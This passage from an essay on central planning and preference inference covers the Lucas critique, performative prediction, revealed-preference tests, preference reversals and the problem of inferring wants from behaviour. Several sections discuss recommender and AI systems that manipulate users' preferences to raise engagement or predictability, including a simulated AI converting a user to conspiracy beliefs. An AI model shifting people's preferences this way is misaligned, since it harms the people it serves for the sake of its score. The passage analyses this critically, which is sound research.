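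The same mistake is easy to make with groceries. Suppose a household buys one £4 bag of coffee a week, but when a one-week offer cuts the price to £3, it buys three bags and then none for a fortnight. A model fitted to weekly prices and sales would predict that the household buys three bags a week at £3. If a planner then fixed the price at £3 permanently, expecting sales to triple, most of the extra coffee would go unsold, because the household had only been stocking up during offers. The model might still have forecast every previous offer correctly. Lucas likewise accepted that the government models were good at short-term forecasting, but argued that this was no evidence that they could evaluate a new policy.

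This argument is compatible with the household having stable tastes. *Fiscal policies in the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina* summarises the economist Thomas Sargent's view that preferences and technologies are "deep parameters", which stay the same when policy changes. A planner who worked out how much coffee the household likes to drink, and how much it can store, could predict what it would do at a permanent £3. Lucas's critique therefore fits with Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes, and is a reason to estimate tastes rather than habits. The critique is much more damaging if Buchanan is right, because then there are no fixed preferences for the planner to find.

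Abolishing prices altogether would also make people's choices less informative. When coffee costs £4 and tea £2, a household that buys another bag of coffee passes up two boxes of tea, so the purchase shows something about how much it values each. If both were free, taking the coffee would show only that the household would rather have it than not. Records from before the change would still contain the old trade-offs, but Sex, Drugs and Economics, in *Big data and artificial intelligence may not make pure command or socialist economies...* (2023), argues that after a move to a command economy the existing data would become steadily more outdated, until no relevant data existed. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde (2021), writing about whether machine learning could produce better legal rules, lists the availability of data and the Lucas critique as barriers, but considers getting people to reveal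 information truthfully an even more serious one.

Lucas argued that economists may be able to estimate how people respond to a new policy if the government follows a stable rule that everyone understands. Policy makers who want to forecast citizens' responses, he wrote, "must take the latter into their confidence". A planner that published its rules and kept to them would be much easier to model than one that improvised. But economists estimate θ(λ) from past variation in λ, and a market economy's records contain no examples of life without markets.

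### Keeping prices for consumer goods

The simplest reply is that a planned economy need not abolish these prices. Dapprich and Greenwood describe a scheme in which people buy consumer goods with tokens that cannot circulate as money, and planners adjust prices and output in response to sales, as in Cockshott and Cottrell's system. A household that buys coffee still gives up tea, so its purchases are still evidence of its preferences, and new records replace the old ones. Planners could also publish the pricing rule and keep to it, as Lucas recommended.

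Boettke and colleagues object that Cockshott and Cottrell offer no mechanism to bring the labour needed to make a good into line with what consumers will pay for it. That seems wrong, since the scheme's rule is to produce more of any good that sells for more than the value of the labour needed to make it. A more serious weakness is that the scheme relies on demand changing slowly. Dapprich and Greenwood suggest that machine learning could reduce this weakness by forecasting changes in demand from past consumption, though they accept that neither markets nor algorithms will forecast them perfectly.

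For new products, they propose that planners consider only what is likely to be feasible within a couple of years, and they think engineers could still work on ideas the planners had never thought of. That keeps the list of candidates manageable, but planners still wouldn't know which products people will want. Boettke and colleagues argue that centralising such decisions leaves fewer people in a position to recognise a good idea. Planners could reduce the problem by letting many teams offer their inventions for sale, but they would still have to decide how to divide materials such as steel among the teams.

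## The case that a system able to predict demand would also shape it

Planners who can't predict which new products people will want may still influence those wants, because they decide what the shops sell. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), that private companies already had this kind of influence.

### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

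Economists usually defend higher production by saying it satisfies people's wants. Galbraith replied that this defence works only if the wants arise independently of production. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash, and agreed that it would make sense to help him find the goods. But if the man had raised the demons himself, and every purchase stirred them up further, he might be better off with fewer demons than with more goods. Galbraith thought rich societies resembled this second case, because people come to want what their neighbours have and companies advertise to create a desire for what they are about to sell. He concluded that we can't assume a society is better off when it produces more.

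Hayek argued in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961) that learned wants can still be important. He thought people were probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learned all their other wants from other people. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, but that doesn't make literature unimportant, and schools deliberately teach children to enjoy it.

Hayek is right that the origin of a want doesn't determine how important the want is, but a narrower version of Galbraith's point still holds. If a company creates a want and then satisfies it, the sale alone is no evidence that the customer is better off than if the company had done neither.

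Hayek also denied that any producer could "determine" what people want. Each company's advertisements compete with those of its rivals and with the example of the customer's neighbours. Galbraith's evidence doesn't refute this. He pointed to the size of advertising budgets (about $110 billion in 1987, according to a later edition). Such spending shows that companies expect advertising to sell things, but not whether it creates new wants or moves customers between brands.

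This second reply depends on there being many producers. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine consumers' wants. He also observed that people without firm habits tend to learn what they want from their neighbours and from displays of goods. A central system would control all the displays, though it could not easily control the neighbours. Hayek's defence of competing companies therefore gives little reason to think that a single planner would not shape demand.

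### The incentive to make people predictable

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, argues that the business of predicting behaviour gives companies a reason to change it. In a 2019 Harvard Gazette interview, *High tech is watching you*, she says that technology companies turn records of behaviour into predictions and sell them to advertisers, and that competition to make better predictions eventually led them to intervene in the behaviour itself. The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism* gives the example of a Facebook service that identifies people who are likely to switch brands, so that advertisers can intervene.

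That example shows how predictions help companies influence people, but not that influencing people improves the predictions. If the advertiser succeeds, the customer stays and the forecast that they would leave is wrong.

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an algorithm rewarded for clicks can raise its score either by learning what a user likes or by changing the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. This can happen without anyone intending it, because trial and error will favour whatever raises the score. Russell believes that social media algorithms have already changed users in this way by pushing them towards extreme political views, which he says make their clicks more predictable.

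A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*..., accepts that recommender systems could in principle change people's preferences but doubts that this was happening yet. It argues that any gain from doing so would probably be tiny compared with random noise and with the gain from showing people what they already like. It adds that introducing someone to a new YouTube channel makes their later clicks easier to predict without changing their tastes. These are good objections to Russell's claim that such algorithms are to blame for the resurgence of fascism. The incentive to change preferences is easier to establish, because it follows from arithmetic.

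### A forecast that makes itself true

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose a central system forecasts the share of households, f, that will want a bread maker next month, and makes that many. People see bread makers in shops and in their friends' kitchens, and the share who want one turns out to be

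y = 0.3 + 0.5f.

Suppose too that a waiting list records everyone who wants a bread maker and can't get one. If the system forecasts zero and makes none, 30% of households want one. The next month it forecasts 30%, and 45% want one. It then forecasts 45%, and 52.5% want one. The error halves each month as the forecast f approaches 60%, where it equals demand, 0.3 + 0.5f.

The planners would see demand for bread makers grow and then level off at 60% of households, and might conclude that they had discovered a popular product. But their records would end the same way if 60% of households wanted bread makers regardless of the forecast. To find out whether their forecasts were affecting demand, the planners would have to get one wrong on purpose. If they made enough bread makers for only 40% of households and demand fell to 50%, they would know that their own supply was creating some of the demand.

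Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast like 60% performatively stable because refitting the model to the data that the forecast produces gives the same forecast again. They prove that repeated refitting reaches a stable point if outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecast and the measure of error is well behaved. In the bread maker example, refitting reaches a stable point because the strength of the response, 0.5, is less than 1.

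The stable forecast predicts total demand exactly, but another forecast may predict individual households better. Suppose the system gives every household a probability f of wanting a bread maker, and its error is the average of (outcome − f)², where the outcome is 1 for a household that wants one and 0 for a household that doesn't. At the stable forecast of 60%, the error is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If the system instead forecasts 100% and makes a bread maker for everybody, 80% of households want one and the error falls to 0.20, because the extra supply has made households more alike and so easier to predict. The system therefore has the incentive Russell describes, even though nobody pays it for clicks.

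The incentive can also work against a product. If the response is weaker, so that y = 0.3 + 0.2f, the stable forecast is 37.5%, but a forecast of about 33% has the lowest average error. The system does slightly better by discouraging a minority taste, which again makes households more alike. A system scored only on total demand would not have this incentive.

In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, because people would react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast could allow for these reactions and still come true. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts these proofs and shows how to find such forecasts efficiently from data, for any outcome that stays within fixed limits.

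These forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. Perdomo writes that the forecaster would seem to anyone checking the results to be "just a great predictor" with no influence. He also constructs a case in which perfectly calibrated forecasts explain none of the variation between outcomes, although other forecasts would have done much better. A planner could therefore make calibrated forecasts even when people react to them, but good calibration would not show that the planner had no influence on what people want.

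### Recommenders with simulated users

A bread maker may become more popular because people have learned that it exists, without any change in their underlying tastes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied changes in preferences themselves, using simulated users whose true preferences they could check.

Each simulated user's preference was a direction on a circle, as was each item, and items closer to the user's preference produced more engagement. At each step the recommender offered a selection of items, the user chose one with some randomness, and the user's preference then drifted towards preferences that the expected future selections would satisfy. Users chose less randomly when their preferences lay in either of two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from users whose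 preferences drifted there.

Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximise engagement with the next choice and another to maximise it over the long run. A third was also trained for long-run engagement, but its score also counted how well its recommendations suited the preferences users started with and those they would have developed under random recommendations. The table gives the average total engagement for each recommender, scored in three ways.

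| Preferences used for scoring | Next choice only | Long run | Long run, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender did best on the first row, which is closest to what a company can measure. But the items it led users to choose had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. It moved most users into one region of the circle. The recommender that accounted only for the next choice moved them in the same direction, but not as far.

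This shows that the incentive can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting in which changing people's preferences would benefit the recommender, and they say that real settings may not have this property. More hopefully, a model trained only on past selections and choices correctly ranked the third recommender as safer than the second. However, it overestimated how well the second scored by users' initial preferences, giving 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08.

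A recommender can sometimes avoid shifting its users' preferences. Dean and Morgenstern's *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) models users whose preferences change whenever they see an item, so even finding out what they like changes it. In this model, a system that knows a user's initial preferences and has varied enough content can choose a mixture that keeps those preferences roughly the same. A planner with a varied enough stock of goods could in theory do the same, but would need to know people's preferences from before planning began.

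### Evidence from real users

Experiments with people support parts of this argument. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) followed more than 1,000 users of the film site MovieLens for six months. They randomly divided the 750 films that the site rated most suitable for each user into three groups. The site could recommend films in the first group, the researchers only asked users what they expected of films in the second, and they left the third alone. Users watched 1.2% of the films in the third group. Asking about a film added 0.2 percentage points, while allowing the site to recommend it added 1.8.

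MovieLens therefore increased demand for the films it predicted people would like. Much of the effect seems to have come through beliefs, because when users were unsure about a film, a recommendation moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. This fits Stigler and Becker's view that persuasion changes what people believe about a product while their tastes stay fixed. Even less persuasion can change behaviour. *Performative Power* (2022) calculates from earlier data that moving a search advertisement from the second slot to the first raises clicks by about 21%.

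*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a real platform, in which a temporary campaign to promote a social good changed users' behaviour. The recommender learned from the new behaviour and rearranged their feeds, and users remained more engaged after the campaign ended. This is good evidence that a feedback loop can make a brief change in behaviour last, but weaker evidence that anyone's tastes changed, because the recommender may have detected interests that users already had.

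The best evidence of a change in what people want comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a language model every weekday for four weeks, and adjusted its internal workings to make it anything from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. People rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the same period, people became sadder when conversations ended, especially with the warmer versions, although most of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. The warm versions also increased people's intentions to seek AI companionship in future, but four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for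 their psychological or social health.

A company that counted return visits might see this as a success while its customers enjoyed the product less and less. But the researchers in this experiment chose how warm the model would be. None of these studies shows an algorithm learning by itself to change people's tastes because that made them easier to predict, so Russell's full claim still rests on theory and simulation.

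That gap is hard to close. As *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) explains, platforms' policies limit what researchers can test on real users, and most field studies are short, while simulations can run for any length of time but depend on their assumptions. Simulating users with language models doesn't remove this difficulty. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users who saw only action and horror films came to rate those genres more highly, but real viewers might have become bored.

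People can also change their behaviour to influence the system. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found that participants used the like and dislike buttons more when they believed the algorithm took those buttons into account, although the algorithm was the same for everyone. Similarly, households that knew how a planner forecast demand might join the waiting list for a product they only mildly wanted, to keep it in production. The planner's data would then partly reflect these attempts to influence it.

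### Which preferences should count

A planner who knew exactly how people's wants would change would still have to decide which wants to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. It isn't clear whether the assistant should follow her earlier instructions or her later ones.

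To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues model a person as having a state of mind, θ, and a reward function, R_θ, that scores the AI's actions from the perspective of θ. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so the same action can get a different score depending on which θ is used to evaluate it.

In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first one scores −100 and turns him into a believer. He then scores each further one at +100, so the total is −100 after one theory, 0 after two and +100 after three. An AI that maximises the total of Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

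Continuing to use Bob's original preferences is an imperfect remedy. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the AI first learns what he likes, the AI will keep him a believer, and will even pull him back if he changes his mind. This rule can also make people miserable. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI following his original preferences would encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one.

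Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, including judging everything by the person's final preferences, planning only one step ahead, and using the preferences the person would have developed without the AI. Each rule either rewards influence that seems objectionable in some case or is so cautious that the AI can hardly act. The most cautious rule allows an action only if, in every state of mind they could reach, the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction, so in Bob's case the AI can do nothing.

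These are toy examples, and Carroll and colleagues call for work with real human data. But the AI in the examples already knows every reward function and how it will change, so better data alone would not remove the problem. Carroll and colleagues also note that changing the story while keeping the numbers the same can make the influence seem welcome. If the AI were introducing Bob to novels he would come to love, few people would object to the initial −100.

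One way to tell these cases apart is to ask people how they want their preferences to change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) observes that people generally welcome changes they bring about themselves through learning or experience, but not changes that others impose without permission. Someone who signs up for a music course, for example, wants to acquire a taste. Asking people seems the most promising approach, provided the planner asks before the change, since Bob the believer would afterwards approve of what the AI had done to him. It would work less well for tastes that people can't imagine having until they have them.

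The cautious rules would be especially hard to apply in a central system, because they require comparing each action with doing nothing. Bob's AI can leave him alone, and a streaming service can offer films at random. But a planner who supplies all the shops has to put something on the shelves, and that choice will affect what some people come to want.

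## Whether choices reveal one consistent set of wants

Rules for protecting people's initial preferences assume that those preferences form a single ranking. If someone's choices contradict one another, they don't reveal a single ranking that a planner could respect. Economists can check for such contradictions using only data on prices and purchases.

### Two shopping trips that no ranking fits

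Suppose a man buys only apples and pears. In the first week apples cost £1 and pears £2, and he buys one apple and two pears for £5. In the second week the prices swap, and he buys two apples and one pear, again for £5.

In the first week, the second week's basket would have cost him only £4. He turned it down even though he would have had £1 left for more fruit. If he prefers more fruit to less, he must rank the first basket strictly higher. In the second week the first basket would have cost £4, so by the same reasoning he must rank the second basket strictly higher. No ranking can do both. (The assumption that he prefers more to less is essential, because someone who didn't care what he ate could buy anything without contradicting himself.)

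Contradictions can also run through longer loops, such as choosing A over B one week, B over C the next and C over A the week after. The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, rules out every loop in which at least one rejected basket was strictly cheaper than the one the person bought instead. By Afriat's theorem, a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when every purchase on it fits a single continuous utility function that always gives a higher number to a basket with more in it. Such loops clearly rule out a function of this kind, but *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) calls it surprising that their absence is enough to guarantee that one exists.

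Because one slip fails the test, economists also measure how badly people fail. The usual measure, the critical cost efficiency index, shrinks each budget to a fraction e of what the person spent and treats a basket as rejected only if it cost no more than this reduced budget. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. The man with the fruit spent £5 each week and could have bought the other basket for £4, or 0.8 of his spending. If e is above 0.8, the other basket is still strictly cheaper than the reduced budget, so the contradiction remains. At exactly 0.8, the reduced budget is £4 and he could be indifferent between the baskets. His index is therefore 0.8, and a ranking can explain his choices if we allow that he wastes up to 20% of his money.

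### Scores in experiments and in the supermarket

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each participant chose 25 times how to divide points between two accounts, only one of which, picked at random, would pay out. The exchange rate between the accounts varied with each choice. The average consistency index was 0.881, which means the budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions in a participant's choices. In a related experiment, described in *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, simulated participants who chose at random averaged 0.60.

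People's choices were therefore much more consistent than random choices would be, but consistent choices are not always sensible. Someone who put every point in the first account would score a perfect 1, even though the accounts were equally likely to pay out and the second was often cheaper. To detect such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the two accounts swapped, and recalculated the index, and the average fell to 0.733.

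Households also had 15–19% more wealth when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher, after allowing for income, education and other differences. Choi and colleagues took this as evidence that the test measures a general ability to make good decisions.

If so, people who choose consistently in the experiment should also shop consistently. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this on 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They compared two years of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases with the customer's 22 choices in an experiment like the Dutch one. Average consistency scores were almost the same, at 0.946 in the supermarket and 0.941 in the experiment, but customers' scores in the two settings were not correlated. Even within the supermarket, customers' scores for one pair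 of years correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19 with their scores for another pair.

The supermarket average is also limited evidence of consistency. Chen and colleagues repeatedly shuffled each person's spending patterns among the budgets that person had faced, and recalculated the index each time. They classed someone as an approximate utility maximiser if fewer than 5% of the shuffles scored higher than the real choices. In the experiment 77% of people met this standard, but in the supermarket only 23% did. Shoppers who fail the test can still be predictable. A household that spends nearly the same share of its budget on meat every month is very easy to forecast, but it can fail because shuffling near-identical months changes little.

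Some of the inconsistency had identifiable causes. Customers' choices in spring did not fit the same ranking as their choices in autumn and winter, partly because customers shifted towards vegetables in spring. Purchases also differed between mealtimes and other times, and between discounted and full-price goods. A planner could allow for the season and the time of day. Some of the remaining inconsistency may be measurement error, because Chen and colleagues had to combine many cuts of meat into a single monthly price.

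### Why long receipts nearly always pass

Using only two broad categories kept the test demanding. Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that, for a fixed number of shopping trips, the share of all possible choices that satisfy GARP approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. In their example with two trips, about 82% of possible choices pass with two goods and about 95% with three. In their simulations, based on how much prices varied in Denver grocery data, over 95% of random choices passed once there were eleven goods for ten trips, or twenty goods for fifty trips.

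This is because prices, relative to the shopper's budget, cannot fall on average at every step around a loop. At some step, the shopper must have been able to afford a basket even though these prices were higher on average than when they bought it. This can happen only if the basket consisted largely of goods that had stayed cheap. That is common with two goods, but with hundreds, a randomly chosen basket spreads the money across many of them and rarely favours the ones that stayed cheap.

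Researchers can make the test stricter by assuming that people shop in stages, for example by first dividing their money among meat, vegetables and snacks, then choosing within each group. With 24 goods and ten trips, Crawford and Tian find that sorting the goods into six groups of four cuts the share of random choices that pass from over 99.9% to at most 7%. But a household that fails this stricter test may still rank goods consistently and not shop in stages.

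The full record from a household's loyalty card, with its thousands of products, would therefore probably pass GARP, but the planner would learn very little from that result. Afriat's theorem would guarantee that some utility function fits the record, but many others would usually fit it too, and they could give different predictions of what the household will buy when prices change. Passing also doesn't require reflecting on what one wants. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports no GARP violations in worms' average choices between two kinds of bacteria.

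### Answers that depend on the question

A more direct test for a single ranking is to ask about the same options in two ways. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) did this with pairs of bets. In one pair, the first bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the second offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs were almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94.

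In the first experiment, 173 male students chose one bet from each of several such pairs. About an hour later, they stated the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each bet. If both answers came from one ranking, people would put the higher price on the bet they had chosen. Instead, 127 of the 173 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal was rare. The students rated their preferences just as strong when they reversed them as when they didn't, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals.

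These bets were imaginary, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran another experiment in which 14 men played for real money, with long instructions and reminders of their earlier answers. When the men chose the safer bet, they still priced the riskier one higher 56% of the time. One student, interviewed about two of these bets, had chosen the safer one three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but had priced the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

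Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down for the odds and the possible loss. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so the prize matters less. A further experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. The larger the riskier bet's prize was relative to the safer one's, the more people priced the riskier bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the prize's relative size had almost no relation to how many people chose that bet (−0.03).

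In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott reported experiments designed to "discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". The reversals persisted, and were if anything more common when participants played for real money. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found them among casino patrons in Las Vegas. The most effective remedy that Collins and James (2015) describe is having people set prices in a market with several participants instead of alone, which made reversals less frequent.

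Reversals are a problem for the idea of a single ranking, but they are quite predictable. Someone who knows whether a student will be asked to choose between two bets or to price them can forecast that the student will choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. A planner would still have to decide which answer to act on, because supplying what people price highest would lead to different results from supplying what they choose.

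Irrelevant numbers can also affect the prices people state. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then asked each student for the highest price they would pay. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

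Yet nearly all the students offered more for the better of two wines. In Chen and colleagues' summary, people were swayed by arbitrary anchors but still responded consistently to significant changes in price, quantity and quality. A consistency test could therefore miss the anchor's effect, because someone whose first price was arbitrary can make every later choice consistent with it.

Later experiments found weaker anchoring. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found little of it for ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated a related experiment, in which people named a price for listening to unpleasant noises, and found a much smaller effect than the original. The threefold difference for the keyboard is therefore not a reliable estimate of the usual effect. Anchoring probably matters least for purchases like the household's weekly coffee, because people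 have seen years of actual prices.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) tested whether people notice when they don't get what they chose. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected only about a quarter of the swaps. Many explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by mentioning features that only the face they had rejected had.

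This effect, called choice blindness, is a good reason to distrust people's explanations of their choices. It is weaker evidence that the choices themselves were arbitrary, because a person may reliably prefer one face and still forget which one they chose. Little depended on the answers, and people would presumably notice a swap sooner if the choice mattered more to them, as when buying a sofa.

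### How much of the irregularity is noise

Some choices that appear inconsistent follow regular but more complicated rules that older theories missed. Peterson and colleagues (2021) collected choices between gambles on about ten thousand different problems, far more than earlier experiments had used, and trained neural networks to predict them. With enough data, the networks outperformed the theories that psychologists and economists had devised. The best networks allowed the value of a gamble to depend on which other gamble was on offer, which a single fixed utility function cannot do.

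To measure how much a theory misses, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) proposed a score called completeness:

completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the theory) / (error of a naive guess − lowest achievable error).

Fudenberg and colleagues found that a standard psychological theory of risk was about 95% complete in predicting the prices people put on simple gambles. A better formula using the same information would therefore have improved the predictions very little, though the remaining errors were still large. Completeness is the share of the possible improvement over a naive guess that a theory achieves. For example, if a naive guess has an error of 100 and the best possible prediction from the same information has an error of 60, a theory with an error of 70 achieves 30 of the 40 points of possible improvement, so it is 75% complete.

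But the lowest achievable error depends on what the forecaster knows, because what looks like noise may have a cause that nobody has measured. For example, if a household buys ice cream only on hot days, its purchases look partly random to a forecaster without temperature data.

Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, looked for hidden structure in one kind of noisy choice. They combined data from 1,392 people playing a game with two slot machines, more than a million plays in total. In each round, players first saw four results from the machines, then made either one free choice or six. It makes sense to pick the machine that looks better when only one choice is left, but with six, trying the other machine can help because the player can use what they learn.

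Players' first free choices were more variable when they had six choices to make than when they had one. If this variability followed some complicated rule, a powerful enough model should have learned it and narrowed the gap in predictability between the two conditions. A simple statistical model fitted to each player correctly predicted, on average, 79.9% of first choices when players had one choice and 73.7% when they had six. Neural networks that took account of each player's identity raised these averages to 81.9% and 75.9%, but the gap stayed at about six percentage points.

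Luo and colleagues also checked two other explanations for the gap. It was already present in each player's first game, so it didn't come only from learning the task, and giving the networks information from earlier games didn't remove it. Within the longer games, choices became more predictable as players had fewer left to make, which fits the idea that the variability helped them explore.

This is good evidence that exploratory choices can't be fully predicted from this sort of data. Other data might predict them better, because the networks had no information about what a player was thinking or what their brain was doing just before each choice. A shopper deciding whether to try an unfamiliar product faces a similar decision, since they can buy it again if they like it. If shoppers behave like the players, even a very good model will be less accurate at predicting whether they try the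 product than whether they buy their usual coffee.

### Why perfect prediction would still leave wants unknown

Rubinstein and Salant's imaginary person, who systematically picks what they want least, is perfectly predictable, but anyone who infers wants from choices would get this person's wants wrong. The same difficulty arises with ordinary people. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using two components. The reward function, R, scores every action in every situation by how much the person wants it. The planner, p, is the person's way of making decisions, including their biases, and it turns those scores into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

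Suppose a household always buys coffee rather than tea. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

- The household gets a score of 1 for whatever it actually does and 0 for anything else, and always picks the action with the highest score.
- It gets −1 for whatever it actually does and 0 for anything else, and always picks the action with the lowest score.
- It gets 0 whatever it does, and buys coffee out of a fixed habit that has no goal.

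The household may want coffee, it may want to avoid coffee and always fail, or it may want nothing. Watching it for longer won't show which explanation is right, because all three kinds of explanation can fit any behaviour.

Simplicity gives little basis for choosing among the three explanations above. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that can write the explanation out. Any explanation that fits already contains the household's behaviour, since applying p to R produces it. A few more instructions can turn that behaviour into any of the three, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest explanation that fits.

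Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. Any plausible account of what someone wants and how their biases get in the way can be reversed, so that every score is flipped and the person pursues low scores instead of high ones. The reversed account predicts exactly the same behaviour and takes hardly any extra code. These results hold for any programming language in which the necessary instructions are short, which seems a mild condition.

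Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the true explanation is probably more complex than the three odd ones. A full account of a person's biases would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects their offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. The habit explanation can leave this out because it only lists what the person does.

The argument assumes that the observer can predict the person's behaviour perfectly, so it doesn't count against forecasting familiar purchases. All three explanations imply that the household will buy coffee next week, but they differ on whether it would be worse off without coffee. A central system would need to know this to decide whether to replace coffee with something else. It would also need to choose between the explanations to forecast behaviour in situations its records didn't cover.

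People do, however, infer one another's wants all the time, and often agree. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example of someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you, whom you assume to be angry. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. A programmer could build in such assumptions. One example is that people usually do better at getting what they want than they would by acting at random, which rules out the household that wants to avoid coffee but always fails.

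This reply mostly works for groceries, where hardly anyone would take the odd explanations seriously. It works less well for someone who resolves to stop smoking and then buys cigarettes. Some people would call the purchase a preference and others a lapse, and both descriptions fit the till records. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that changing the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. A central system would have to pick one set of assumptions for everyone, and it could not work out which from more purchase data.

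### What people click and what they say they want

Online services already have to make this kind of decision, because what people click on often differs from what they say they want. Gorman and Armstrong recount that Netflix once ran a competition to predict customers' film ratings, but later found their behaviour more useful to the business than their ratings. It based its recommendations first on how much people watched and eventually on whether they kept subscribing.

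To show what can go wrong, Gorman and Armstrong simulated 150 users of a video service. Each video matched a user's tastes to some extent, in features such as genre and storyline, and also matched the user's weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. If a is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and b is the distance between the video and their weaknesses, the probability that the user watched to the end was

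exp(−a² − b²).

Both kinds of match made users equally likely to finish a video, but only a match with their tastes benefited them. Gorman and Armstrong scored the benefit as 10 − 100a², where 0 meant that the user would have done just as well doing something else.

When a recommender with full information about users picked the videos they were most likely to finish, they finished about 77% of them. Their average benefit was about −2.4, so they would have been better off not watching. When another recommender picked the videos closest to users' tastes, they finished only about 46%, but their average benefit was about +3. Someone who judged the two systems by viewing figures would choose the one that made users worse off.

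The size of this gap depends on the simulation's assumption that weaknesses affect viewing as much as tastes do, so it can't be used to estimate the gap on a real service. Gorman and Armstrong also cite an experiment in which some users clicked because they had trouble finding the information they were looking for. A system that counted those clicks as successes would tend to make the information harder to find.

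Asking people what they want would expose some of these mistakes, although the experiments on reversals and anchors give reason not to trust every answer. If a user asks for documentaries and then watches quiz shows, the viewing record alone would not reveal the mismatch. The user may have given in to a weakness, or may have wanted to sound serious in the survey.

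## How well one person's choices can be predicted

A planner may be able to predict that a viewer will ask for documentaries and then watch quiz shows, even without knowing which the viewer really wants. Researchers have recently tested such predictions with digital twins. A digital twin is a language model that is given data about one real person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. If twins were accurate, a planner could ask them about products not yet on sale.

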